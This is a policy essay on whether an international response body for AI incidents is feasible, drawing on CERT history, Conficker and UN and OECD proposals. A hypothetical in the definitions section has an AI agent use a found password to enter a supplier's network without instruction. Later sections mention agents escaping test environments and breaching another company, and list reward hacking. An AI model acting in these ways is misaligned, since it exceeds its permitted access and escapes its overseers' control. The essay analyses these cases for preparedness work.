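# An international emergency response body for AI incidents: proposals, precedents and feasibility

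## What an emergency response team does, and what counts as an AI incident

A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives reports of security problems in computer systems, warns the people at risk and coordinates the repair. Many teams instead use the name computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which means the same thing. That name spread because the first team, founded in 1988, trademarked "CERT", according to *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (Skierka, Morgus and colleagues, 2015). Companies, universities and governments now run hundreds of these teams. AI systems also fail, and people use them to do harm. The damage can cross a border as easily as a computer worm does, which raises the question of whether an international body could do for AI incidents what these teams do for computer security.

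There are three main ideas for how to organise an international response to AI incidents. States could create a new, dedicated international body that handles only AI incidents. They could extend the work of existing cyber teams, which already deal with software flaws and break-ins, to cover AI incidents. Or they could link their national authorities, with each country handling its own incidents and following agreed procedures for when and how to tell the others.

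### One flaw, from report to repair

Dnsmasq is a free program that many home routers use to look up the numerical address behind a website's name. By February 2026 several people had found that an attacker could plant false addresses in its memory by sending it malformed data. Someone who typed a bank's name might then land on the attacker's site.

The case went to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, the same team that began in 1988. CERT/CC practises coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which those who can fix a flaw are told first and the public is told once there is a fix. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists the steps as discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

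Responders use the term triage for validation and prioritisation, which involve checking that a report is right, matching it against others and deciding how urgent it is. In this case much of that work fell to Simon Kelley, who maintains dnsmasq. Kelley described it in an announcement that an Oracle engineer forwarded to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation*). Kelley had spent a couple of months on bug reports, "weeding duplicates (so many duplicates!)" and separating bugs that required a private warning to vendors from those that were better fixed in the open at once. Kelley admitted that these judgements were subjective.

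CERT/CC's *dnsmasq contains several vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the dates of the private warnings. The centre contacted Kelley on 10 February and most makers of Linux systems over the next two days. It contacted router makers such as Asus, Netgear and TP-Link on 23 February, but did not contact Oracle until 19 March. The number of flaws in the case seems to have grown during this time. Vendors that replied in February confirmed only one flaw, while those that replied from late March onwards mostly gave answers on five or six.

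On 11 May, ninety days after the first contact, CERT/CC published its warning about six flaws and Kelley released a repaired version. The warning mistakenly told readers to install version 2.93, which Kelley had not finished yet. Coopersmith reported a correction seventeen minutes after circulating the original text.

After publication, the fix still had to be installed before it could protect anyone. Of the 33 vendors on CERT/CC's list that day, seven had confirmed that the flaws affected their products, one had ruled it out, and the other 25 were listed as "unknown". That label did not reliably show who was working on the problem, since dnsmasq itself has it even though its maintainer had just published the fix. But it meant that the owner of a TP-Link router could not tell from the warning whether the router was at risk. CERT/CC's standing advice is to give participants who stop replying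 the benefit of the doubt and keep trying to reach them.

Kelley also concluded that "long embargoes seem kind of pointless", because so many well-meaning people had found these bugs that attackers must have been able to find them too. The warning partly supports this, as it credits four different people with finding the same address-planting flaw. Kelley attributed the flood of reports to AI-based security research and expected it to continue. Any body that takes in reports about AI will presumably have to deal with the same flood.

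Apart from the flood, this was routine work. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* has fifteen entries from 7 August to 16 September 2026. They cover products such as wireless earbuds, a video game and a few pieces of AI software, and one is a retraction. In one entry, a widely used library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote code from a remote source to disk before checking that the user had agreed. Although this kind of flaw is in an AI product, it is an ordinary programming error with an ordinary fix.

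### Teams that repair and teams that connect

CERT/CC is a coordination centre. CERT/CC's *Coordinator* describes that role as a "relay or information broker" between people who have information and people who can act on it. In the dnsmasq case, CERT/CC did not write the fix or install it.

Other teams work directly on the affected machines. A bank's own response team can disconnect an infected computer from the network and restore it from a backup, because the bank owns the computer. FIRST, the worldwide association of such teams, lists containment and restoration as one service and coordination as another in its *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019), and doesn't expect any team to offer every service. National teams mostly coordinate. Software companies often have a separate team for flaws in their own products, and these product teams produce the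 repairs.

An international AI body would almost certainly have to be a coordination centre, at least at first, because the companies that train and run the most capable models control the servers and user accounts and can shut the models down. Unless states gave the body power to issue orders, it could only ask these companies to act.

The dnsmasq case also involved only a vulnerability, which is a weakness that would let someone break a system's security rules. A vulnerability can go unnoticed for years, and Kelley called these bugs "long-standing". Skierka and colleagues define a computer security incident as a real or suspected adverse event affecting the security of systems or networks. If someone had used the flaw to send a bank's customers to a fake site, that would have been an incident, and responders would have had hours or days, instead of ninety days, to warn victims, preserve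 evidence and shut out the attacker. FIRST lists vulnerability management and incident management as separate areas of work for this reason.

### What counts as an AI incident

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy countries that does not include China. Experts and officials argued over them for more than eighteen months, according to OECD's *Name it to tame it*. In the result, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four sorts of harm qualify:

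- injury to people or damage to their health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard uses the same wording as that of an AI incident, except that the harm has not happened but "could plausibly" follow. A near miss, an event that could have caused an incident but did not, therefore counts as a hazard. A serious AI incident involves a death or comparably grave harm. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

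These terms suit statistics better than emergencies. Training a model on someone's copyrighted text can be an AI incident under the OECD definition, but it would not call for an emergency response. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what is serious, and laws that require companies to report incidents set different thresholds. The word "hazard" also covers both standing weaknesses and near misses, which a responder would treat differently. A known trick for getting past a model's safeguards is a standing weakness, much like the dnsmasq flaw. A near miss is an event at a particular time and place, and someone may soon delete the logs of it.

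The definitions also cover events with very different causes. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a case in which fraudsters used AI-generated images and videos to convince a woman that she was in contact with Brad Pitt, and took 830,000 euros from her. This was misuse, because the AI did what its users wanted. The response is to find the users, close their accounts and trace the money.

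Other incidents are malfunctions, in which nobody intends harm. In Australia, an AI tool that writes up medical appointments added a false claim of illegal drug use to a patient's record (AI Incident Database, incident 1695). The record needs correcting, the maker needs to find the fault, and other clinics that use the tool need to know about it.

A control incident might begin when a company sets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to tidy its file storage. The agent lacks a permission it needs, finds an old password in one of the files and uses it to log in to a supplier's network. Nobody told it to do this, and the company's rules forbid it. There is no criminal to arrest, and reporting a bug to the agent's maker would be too slow as a first step. Someone has to stop the agent, cancel the password, find out what else the agent reached and tell the supplier that it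 got into their network. If no damage followed, the OECD would class the event as a hazard.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to classify these events with responders in mind. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written for a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes two categories. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In the second, the AI's use or failure causes the harm. Raunak and Cihon plan to update existing cybersecurity guidance for the first and write new recommendations for the second. Uninstructed action by an agent has no category of its own. The nearest entry is "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and they list it under malfunction along with hallucinations and flattery. That grouping may be adequate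 for a taxonomy, but responders may have to repair a third party's network after an agent acts without instructions, which a chatbot's flattery would not require.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Reporting an incident is different from responding to it, though people often use "incident reporting" to cover both. At the same workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models, presented slides that distinguish three activities (NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

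| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning and prevention | Continuous | Among developers, researchers and governments |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After the event, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Back and forth between internal teams and affected parties |

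The Forum also advised against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. Its members would be the ones filing the reports, so its further advice against tight deadlines deserves some suspicion, but its point about response holds. A regulator that receives a report on time but has nobody to call knows about the incident without being able to contain it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, likewise treats what happens after a report as a separate design question from who reports and what they must report.

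Public incident databases are even less like response teams. Members of the public submit press reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors, some of them volunteers, review and index them. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, counted 547 incidents in the database as of September 2023. Three years later, its incident numbers had reached 1697. The OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor tracks events in real time as the press reports them, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*.

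"Real time" here starts when a journalist publishes. The delay can be long in the volunteer database. It added an October 2024 knife attack on three small boys in Zürich, which the attacker reportedly planned with the help of ChatGPT, as incident 1691 in September 2026, when the case came to trial. A near miss inside a company may never reach the press. Dixon and Frase add that the AI Incident Database and its main rival sort harms by different schemes, which makes their records hard to combine. The OECD has since tried to fix this with a common reporting format of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. But Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, state that the format gives no guidance on what anyone should do after an incident. These are archives, useful for spotting patterns and arguing about policy, and nobody at either one has the job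 of phoning the supplier whose network the agent got into.

### What would make an international body feasible

An international response body for AI is feasible if and only if it can get the information it needs, reach someone able to act on that information, gain the acceptance of the states that matter, and secure funding.

CERT/CC more or less met all four in the dnsmasq case, but circumstances helped. Five people voluntarily gave it the information it needed. With an AI agent, the best evidence is usually in the logs of the company that runs it, and the company may not want to share them. Kelley could also write a fix for dnsmasq, and vendors could distribute it. The maker of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

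CERT/CC, based in Pittsburgh, also gained acceptance easily. SUSE in Germany and Synology in Taiwan both responded to it, and no government had much reason to object to a warning about routers. A warning about what a rival country's most capable model has just done would be more delicate. Skierka and colleagues describe response teams that struggled for years to justify their budgets because security work brings in no revenue. CERT/CC's notes list the US cybersecurity agency CISA as a sponsor, so vendors on several continents depend on a service that one government helps fund.

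## How computer emergency response teams came to work across borders

CERT/CC could reach router makers in Taiwan, China and the United States about the dnsmasq flaws because response teams had spent almost forty years building contacts. No treaty created that network and no organisation runs it. Supporters of each option for AI can cite something in its history, whether that is how quickly the first team was formed, how far the network now reaches, or how much it manages without a central body.

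### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without help from users. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024).

People noticed the worm quickly. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of its users found oddly named files on a machine and contacted fellow students at Berkeley. The Berkeley students had discovered the worm a couple of hours earlier and had already sent a warning across the network.

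In its own history, FIRST calls the reaction to the worm "isolated and uncoordinated", with groups repeating each other's work and arriving at conflicting fixes. An administrator who received two of these fixes had no obvious way to tell which to trust. Warnings also had to travel over the network that the worm was clogging. According to the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the message got through too late to help.

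Within days, two officials at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" in a confidential memo to the agency's head. The officials, Scherlis and Squires, wanted staff on duty around the clock and a single point of coordination, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. On 14 November, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already relied on federal research funding, and the two agreed to put the team there. DARPA announced it on 6 December, according to Claims Journal (2015).

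The first response team took only 34 days to set up, but it needed just one agency with a budget and one willing host, and nothing from any other country.

### From one team to a network

The US Department of Energy soon formed its own team, and others followed. Each had its own funding, reporting rules and constituency, meaning the people it served. The teams found it hard to work together across languages and time zones. In October 1989 another worm, Wank, showed that they had the same coordination problem the first team was supposed to solve. They responded by founding FIRST in 1990 as an association of equals. FIRST lists CERT/CC as a founding member and the host of its earliest meetings.

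CERT/CC also helped other countries create similar teams. It wrote the first training courses and a widely used handbook, and it helped set up teams such as Japan's JPCERT/CC and Australia's AusCERT. Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, has passed resolutions encouraging countries to create national teams and share information across borders. The ITU also attempted to establish a central global response centre, but it never took over the work.

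FIRST's membership gives a rough measure of the spread:

| Year | Member teams | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 188 | 41 |
| 2017 | 387 | 83 |
| 2025 | over 834 | 113 |

The oldest of these figures comes from a CERT/CC slide deck (Houle, 2007, in *FIRST*), and the others come from FIRST (2017) and its latest annual report. *FIRST announces 2026 cyber security conference trio* (SecurityBrief UK, March 2026) gives slightly higher figures of 837 teams in 115 countries. In 2017 FIRST's chairman, Thomas Schreck, said that the association aimed to have a member team in every country "within 10 years" (CyberScoop, *Nonprofit FIRST aims at global coverage for cyber incident responders*, 2017). With a year to go, around eighty countries still have none. Schreck blamed the gaps in membership on a shortage of technical capacity in poorer countries and on mistrust, since many teams are government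 agencies of states that are adversaries.

Response teams also work together through regional groups. APCERT has linked teams in Asia and the Pacific since 2003, including those of China, Japan and South Korea. According to FIRST, APCERT held its 2026 annual meeting jointly with FIRST's regional symposium in Busan, and AfricaCERT did the same in Nairobi. The EU's CSIRTs network, by contrast, was created by law. A 2016 directive required every member state to have a response team and put those teams into a network, with the EU's cybersecurity agency as its secretariat. The directive still let a team refuse to discuss an incident if doing so might prejudice an investigation.

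### Cooperation without a world authority

FIRST cannot order a member to do anything. It describes its participants as teams that "work together voluntarily", and its members keep close control of the association. In June 2026 its board proposed cutting its seats from ten to nine and serving three-year terms, but the proposal fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Full members pay 2,800 dollars a year. If all 834 teams paid in full, dues would total about 2.3 million dollars, which is very little for a worldwide emergency network, but employers pay for the teams' actual work.

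FIRST deliberately makes admission slow. Under its *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*, an applicant needs two existing members as sponsors. One of them visits the applicant's premises, and both write letters of recommendation. The sponsors also sign the applicant's encryption keys to vouch that the keys belong to that team. If a team in Chile then receives an alarming message that appears to come from a team in Poland, it can check that the message is genuine and see which other teams have vouched for the sender.

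Members can then look each other up in a directory, but a contact is more useful if the two people already know each other. FIRST ran or helped run 15 events in 2025 and delivered more than 40 training sessions. Its chief executive, Chris Gibson, told SecurityBrief UK that the organisations that recover fastest are those that have trusted networks before a crisis. Gibson was promoting conferences at the time, but responders who have been through a large incident tend to agree.

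Most teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that FIRST maintains, to show how far information may be shared. Red information is for the named recipients only. Amber information may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it, and a stricter version of the label excludes the clients. Green information may circulate within the security community, and clear information may be shared without limit. The labels have no legal force of their own, so a team that ignores them mainly risks being sent less information in future.

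A common catalogue, which did not exist in 1988, gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that two teams can tell whether they are discussing the same one. The catalogue has grown as authority to issue numbers has been delegated to more organisations, from 26 to more than 500, according to a US official whom FIRST interviewed in 2026. AI incidents have no equivalent catalogue.

### Conficker: a worldwide response, step by step

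The best-documented test of these arrangements came in November 2008, when a worm called Conficker began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It built a botnet, a network of infected computers that one person can control remotely. Microsoft had released a patch four weeks earlier, but one security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it. Most of what follows comes from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

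Each day, the early versions of the worm generated a list of 250 random-looking web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those addresses and leave instructions there. But researchers who analyzed the code could generate the same lists in advance and register the addresses first. The security firm FireEye had tried this against an earlier botnet in 2008. It worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford to continue and the criminals regained control.

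In late January 2009 T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the company that ran the .biz domain, to help block the .biz addresses on the worm's list. Joffe asked ICANN, the non-profit that oversees the internet's naming system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. The Shadowserver Foundation opened a mailing list on 28 January. A few days later many of the people involved met in Atlanta, at a conference that had already been scheduled, and the Conficker Working Group took shape there. By 12 February the group had registered every address that the worm would try over the next ten days.

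Some of the addresses ended in .cn, so the group needed help from a Chinese registry with close ties to the government. Members worried about this and made the request carefully. The Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday and, according to some analysts, took over addresses that already belonged to other people without checking them first. Sharing data was harder. The group pointed its captured addresses at servers that logged which computers contacted them, and it stored the logs at Georgia Tech because rival companies accepted a university as neutral. China kept its own logs, and attempts to exchange data between China and the United States led to conflict within the group. The group's record on sharing data is the less encouraging precedent for an AI body, which would depend far more on getting information than on blocking addresses.

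The worm's author responded in late February with a new version that, from 1 April, would draw on 50,000 addresses a day across the domains of more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the national registries, so it used whatever contacts it could find. Some registries said they would need court orders, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the great majority cooperated. By 1 April the group had blocked every address, and nothing happened that day.

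By then the author had already got around part of the defence. In mid-March the group had missed two or three addresses through human error, and more infected machines upgraded to the new version. Nearly a million did so in total. Machines running that version could pass updates directly to one another, which blocking addresses could not prevent, and on 8 April the author used this route to install spam software and fake security warnings.

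The group's larger failure was in cleaning up infected computers. At least five million were still infected when Rendon's researchers did their interviews, and nobody had identified the malware's author. Members called the cleanup an "absolute failure" and said it was "barely even touched". The group had about a hundred registries to persuade, but the infected computers had millions of owners, many of whom did not know anything was wrong. The group could reach these owners only through internet providers, which members contacted haphazardly through people they knew.

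I would treat Rendon's favourable verdict on the rest with some caution, because it rests on interviews with fifteen members of the group, who also reviewed the draft. Rendon's researchers also concede that the worm's author doesn't seem to have tried very hard. But I see no reason to doubt the members' account of how they worked, since much of it is unflattering.

Most of the core members already knew each other. Few were assigned to the job full-time, and many worked on it at night and at weekends. As the mailing list grew to 300 people, some feared that the worm's author was reading it. One member explained that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything", because people would have left. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also names trust as a critical element. ICANN (2010) put the containment period at nearly a year, and The Rendon Group found members exhausted by it. When asked whether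 they could have handled two such worms at once, one member answered "No chance". Another thought that the Zeus botnet had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

Governments played a small part. Staff of the US government's response team joined the mailing list only in mid-March, and most members who commented said that information flowed to the government but not back. Several thought that a leading role for Washington would have politicised the international work. The interviewees wanted small groups that form for each threat, with shared tools and two to five paid staff, and none recommended a standing organisation to manage all threats. Their view counts against using Conficker to support a new permanent body, although the members were thinking of worms that appear every few years and leave weeks to prepare.

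### The UN norm on response teams

In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. Later that year, the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report.

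The norm is voluntary and carries no penalty. Its second half may matter more, because people are unlikely to send details of an unrepaired flaw to a team that might hand them to its country's hackers. According to FIRST, a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity that opened in March 2026 covers norms among other subjects. An AI response body could presumably claim the same protection only if states recognised it as an authorised team.

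### What made cooperation possible, and what AI lacks

In a 2018 article in *Global Policy* based on interviews with members of response teams, Tanczer, Brass and Carr argue that shared technical knowledge and habits let these teams work together despite political tensions that block diplomats. In *Back to the future* (2023), Krishnan and Hebert, two deans at Carnegie Mellon, proposed a US response team for AI modeled on CERT/CC and assured readers that "We've done this before, and we can do it again." Their university would be an obvious candidate to host it. But response teams developed their shared habits by handling a particular kind of problem, which AI incidents only partly resemble.

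Conficker attacked the same Windows software everywhere. The British, French and German armed forces all had infections, so a warning was useful to all of them and each could act on its own machines. A warning about an AI model would also be useful across borders to some extent, because customers in many countries use the same few models. But when something goes wrong with a model that a company runs only internally, other countries have nothing of their own to check, unless an agent has got out into their networks.

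Responders could also read the worm's code, and within weeks researchers had worked out which addresses the new version would try. Several members said that taking six months would have been too late. But nobody can work out what an AI agent will do next week by reading its parameters. A speaker at FIRST's 2026 conference complained on the association's blog that responders are "defending AI we can't inspect".

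Microsoft could write a fix but could not make people install it, so millions of machines stayed infected. Repair is easier for a company that hosts its own AI model, because customers don't have to install anything. Open-weight models are harder to repair than Windows was, because there may be no fix except a different model.

Everyone in the Conficker group had the same opponent. The worm got in through a flaw in Microsoft's software, but Microsoft had already released a patch, and the blame fell on an unknown criminal. AI-assisted fraud or hacking fits this pattern well, but a control incident doesn't because it has no outside attacker. The Conficker group could also gather its own evidence from decoy computers and captured internet addresses, whereas responders to a control incident would mostly depend on logs from the company that ran the agent.

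The political stakes also seemed low. Some researchers suspected that a state had written Conficker, and China might have been slower to help if that view had been common. The political climate has since worsened. FIRST wrote of 2025 that international cyber conflict "became the norm", and it has suspended members over sanctions and war. Governments also regard the most capable AI models as strategic assets.

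The precedent therefore applies best to criminal misuse of widely available models, where companies and governments share an opponent and a hosting company can cut off access. It applies least well to a loss of control inside a single developer, which is what many supporters of an international body worry about most.

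## The case for a dedicated international body

Computer security is a poor model for handling a loss of control inside an AI developer, which is one reason to want something new. Since 2023, a UN panel, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, and the head of the OECD have raised the idea of an international body with some role in AI emergencies. They had quite different bodies in mind, and most asked for less than an emergency response team.

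### The UN proposal and what became of it

The UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published that December, lists "institutional functions" that the world would need. The sixth is to "monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response". The UN said in its press release that every function on the list requires international cooperation.

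The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), kept little of this function. It recommends a twice-yearly policy dialogue where states could voluntarily share significant incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their own agencies. Because six months could pass between meetings, states would use the dialogue to discuss an emergency after it had ended. None of the report's seven recommendations makes anyone responsible for coordinating a response.

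The advisory body gave two reasons for not recommending an agency: the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. Both reasons concern a large agency. The advisory body considered a small office in the UN Secretariat and an agency that could enforce rules, but no intermediate body like CERT/CC, which coordinates repairs without power over anyone. Its verdict is therefore a weaker argument against a coordination centre than it first appears.

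The final report also leaves open the possibility of creating an agency later, and lists things it might do, including investigating reports of incidents and coordinating emergency responses. It suggests that states might start work on an agency if they faced the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, if developers deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of superintelligence.

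GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, written after the breaches of 2026, describes agents that have since broken out of testing environments and got into other companies' systems. These were limited failures of containment. The advisory body left any decision to member states, but warned that a response might come too late if they waited for a threat to emerge.

The UN has since created the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, neither of which is a response team. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues from the think tank Chatham House, reports the creation of both.

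### The Venice statement

In the same month as the UN's final report, scientists and policy experts from China and the West met in Venice for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also took part.

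IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on each state to develop an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state made a minimum of preparations, including a register of models, disclosure by developers and "tripwires". The statement does not define a tripwire, but the term presumably means a warning sign, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to act.

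Over time, the body could also set standards for checking that states enforce safety rules at home. States that failed to comply might lose access to other countries' markets, which would be a severe penalty for a country with a large AI industry.

In effect, the scientists in Venice proposed a dedicated international body to prepare for incidents, with linked national authorities responsible for responding to and containing them. Zhang said afterwards that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their own policies. Zhang helped to convene the meeting and so is not a neutral source, but the comment suggests that the Chinese participants did not see the plan as hostile to their government.

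### The dialogue in London and the question in New Delhi

On 4 December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents behind closed doors at the Athens Roundtable in London. They included people from the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and companies that train the most capable AI models. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* presents the ideas that attracted notable support, without naming speakers or claiming a consensus.

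Most participants wanted some cross-border infrastructure. The recommendations include secure channels for sharing information about incidents that affect several countries, and reporting standards that are compatible but not identical. AI safety institutes would agree on common protocols for detecting, containing and recovering from incidents, while remaining independent. The recommendations do not include a new response centre. This omission is only weak evidence against one, since participants did not vote, but they came from the kinds of organisations that would have to staff such a centre or report to it.

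Eleven weeks later, on 20 February, the former US diplomat Eileen Donahoe moderated a one-hour session in New Delhi during the week of the AI summit there (transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). She told Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, that some people had called for an international incident response centre, and asked whether it should be a priority and was achievable. She put the question only to Cormann, although ministers from Singapore and Malaysia were also on the panel.

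Cormann did not fully answer the question, but said the most critical thing to build was coordinated transparency and incident reporting. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already filed reports on how they manage AI risks under a G7 code of conduct. The next stage was to share information about failures and near misses through the common reporting framework. He said that "over time, this could evolve into an international" response centre for AI incidents, "coordinating alerts between governments and labs". Companies would not face commercial or legal penalties for reporting in good faith.

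Cormann's remark was encouraging, but he attached no date or budget to it. When Donahoe later asked the panel for priorities for the next twelve months, he called for catching up on every front and declined to pick a single solution. The OECD's framework is also only a reporting form, whereas a response centre would need staff on duty at all hours who can read a report and know which engineer to call.

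### Calls since the breaches of 2026

In October 2026, around 400 researchers, joined by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to enforce safety standards for AI systems, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Their open letter also called for AI breaches to be made public, as Nichols reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). Enforcement was now the main demand, whereas a statement that Hinton and Bengio had backed in Venice two years earlier treated it as a role the body would take on over time.

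Enforcing standards is a regulator's job. Enforcement might prevent some incidents, and publicizing the rest would help other companies learn from them, but neither would stop an AI agent that was already inside a supplier's network.

On 5 December the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum that "released models cannot be recalled" and called for crisis hotlines with China and testing before release, according to Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026). Neither measure needs a new organisation. A hotline is quick to set up and hard to object to, but it mainly helps the two governments it connects. A hospital in a third country would depend on one of them to pass the message on.

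### The argument step by step

Together, these documents support a case for a new response body, though none contains the full argument. The case rests on five claims: AI harms cross borders, one model serves many countries, most states host no frontier developer, no existing body has the mandate to respond, and nobody can devise the arrangements in the middle of a crisis.

An AI incident in one country can come from a model developed in a second and run on computers in a third, as participants in The Future Society's dialogue observed. National regulations stop at the border, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argues that this leaves any single country less able to govern uses of AI that cause harm abroad. But many incidents stay local. When the Australian note-taking tool falsely recorded that a patient used drugs, the clinic and the tool's maker could correct the record themselves.

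Because many countries use the same few models, a fault can appear in all those countries at once. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure at the major providers could bring down systems that depend on them, from banking to food distribution. But this concentration makes part of the response easier, since a company that hosts its own model can reach every customer directly. An international body would be most useful when the company hasn't noticed the problem, doesn't want to admit it, or has released the model's weights and can't take them back.

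The best argument for a dedicated body is that states without a frontier developer have limited control over the AI they rely on. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told the New Delhi session that the technology her country relies on does not originate there and often falls outside its jurisdiction. "We don't always get to set the rules," she said. Most countries have much less influence than Singapore. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them.

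A hotline between two great powers, or a network of the institutes that test advanced models, could leave countries outside the arrangement to learn about an incident from the news. A body with open membership could be required to inform them. However, it could only pass on what companies or host governments told it, so its success would depend more on them than on the countries with the most to gain from it.

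There is also good evidence that no existing body has the mandate to handle a global AI crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues looked at the UN, the OECD, the G20 and several regional groups, and concluded that none yet seems well suited to the task. National arrangements have gaps too. Participants in the London dialogue pointed out that AI safety institutes have technical expertise but no enforcement powers, while regulators have those powers but often lack the expertise. According to GovAI, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

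Wilkinson and colleagues think that improvising the arrangements entirely during a crisis would probably take too long. They cite Covid-19, when governments improvised separately and competed for vaccines. The London participants also doubted that untested plans would work, and noted that a good response depends on working relationships that take years to build.

The history of computer security gives more mixed support for a dedicated body, since the Conficker group improvised a worldwide defence against a computer worm. But the group usually had weeks to prepare for the next stage of the attack. An AI agent moving through other people's networks might give responders only hours.

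### From a missing mandate to a new organisation

The argument is weakest when it moves from the claim that no organisation has this job to the claim that a new one is needed, because states could give the job to an existing organisation. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that no institution is ready and that improvisation is too slow, but still conclude that governance after a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They suggest that the UN's technology office could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, and that governments should give AI safety institutes formal mandates to respond to crises.

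Their evidence is three case studies: the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and Covid-19. Three cases are limited support for a general rule, and the financial crisis can support arguments for or against a new body. They credit the successful response to that crisis partly to institutions that already existed. But in 2009 the G20 countries also created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the world's financial system, and the UN advisory body describes it as a useful model for AI. Covid-19 is harder to use as an argument for a new body, because the world already had a dedicated health agency, the World Health Organization, and it was too weak to coordinate the response.

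Supporters can answer that existing institutions lack necessary members or depend on relationships that new powers could damage. The OECD does not include China. Companies voluntarily give AI safety institutes access to unreleased models, and the London participants thought that enforcement powers would undermine this access. This answer has some force, but a new body would have to persuade the same governments and companies, and it would start without the trust that response teams spent decades building.

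The UN advisory body warned that by the time everyone can see that the world needs a response body, it may be too late to build one. That is a good reason to prepare now, but it applies equally to preparing through existing institutions.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that states draft agreements in advance and keep them ready until a crisis makes them politically possible. This approach worked for hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases used in refrigeration. A full draft of an amendment to phase them down existed for years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. States could likewise design a response body for AI and debate its powers before anyone needed to use them.

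### What the proposals leave open

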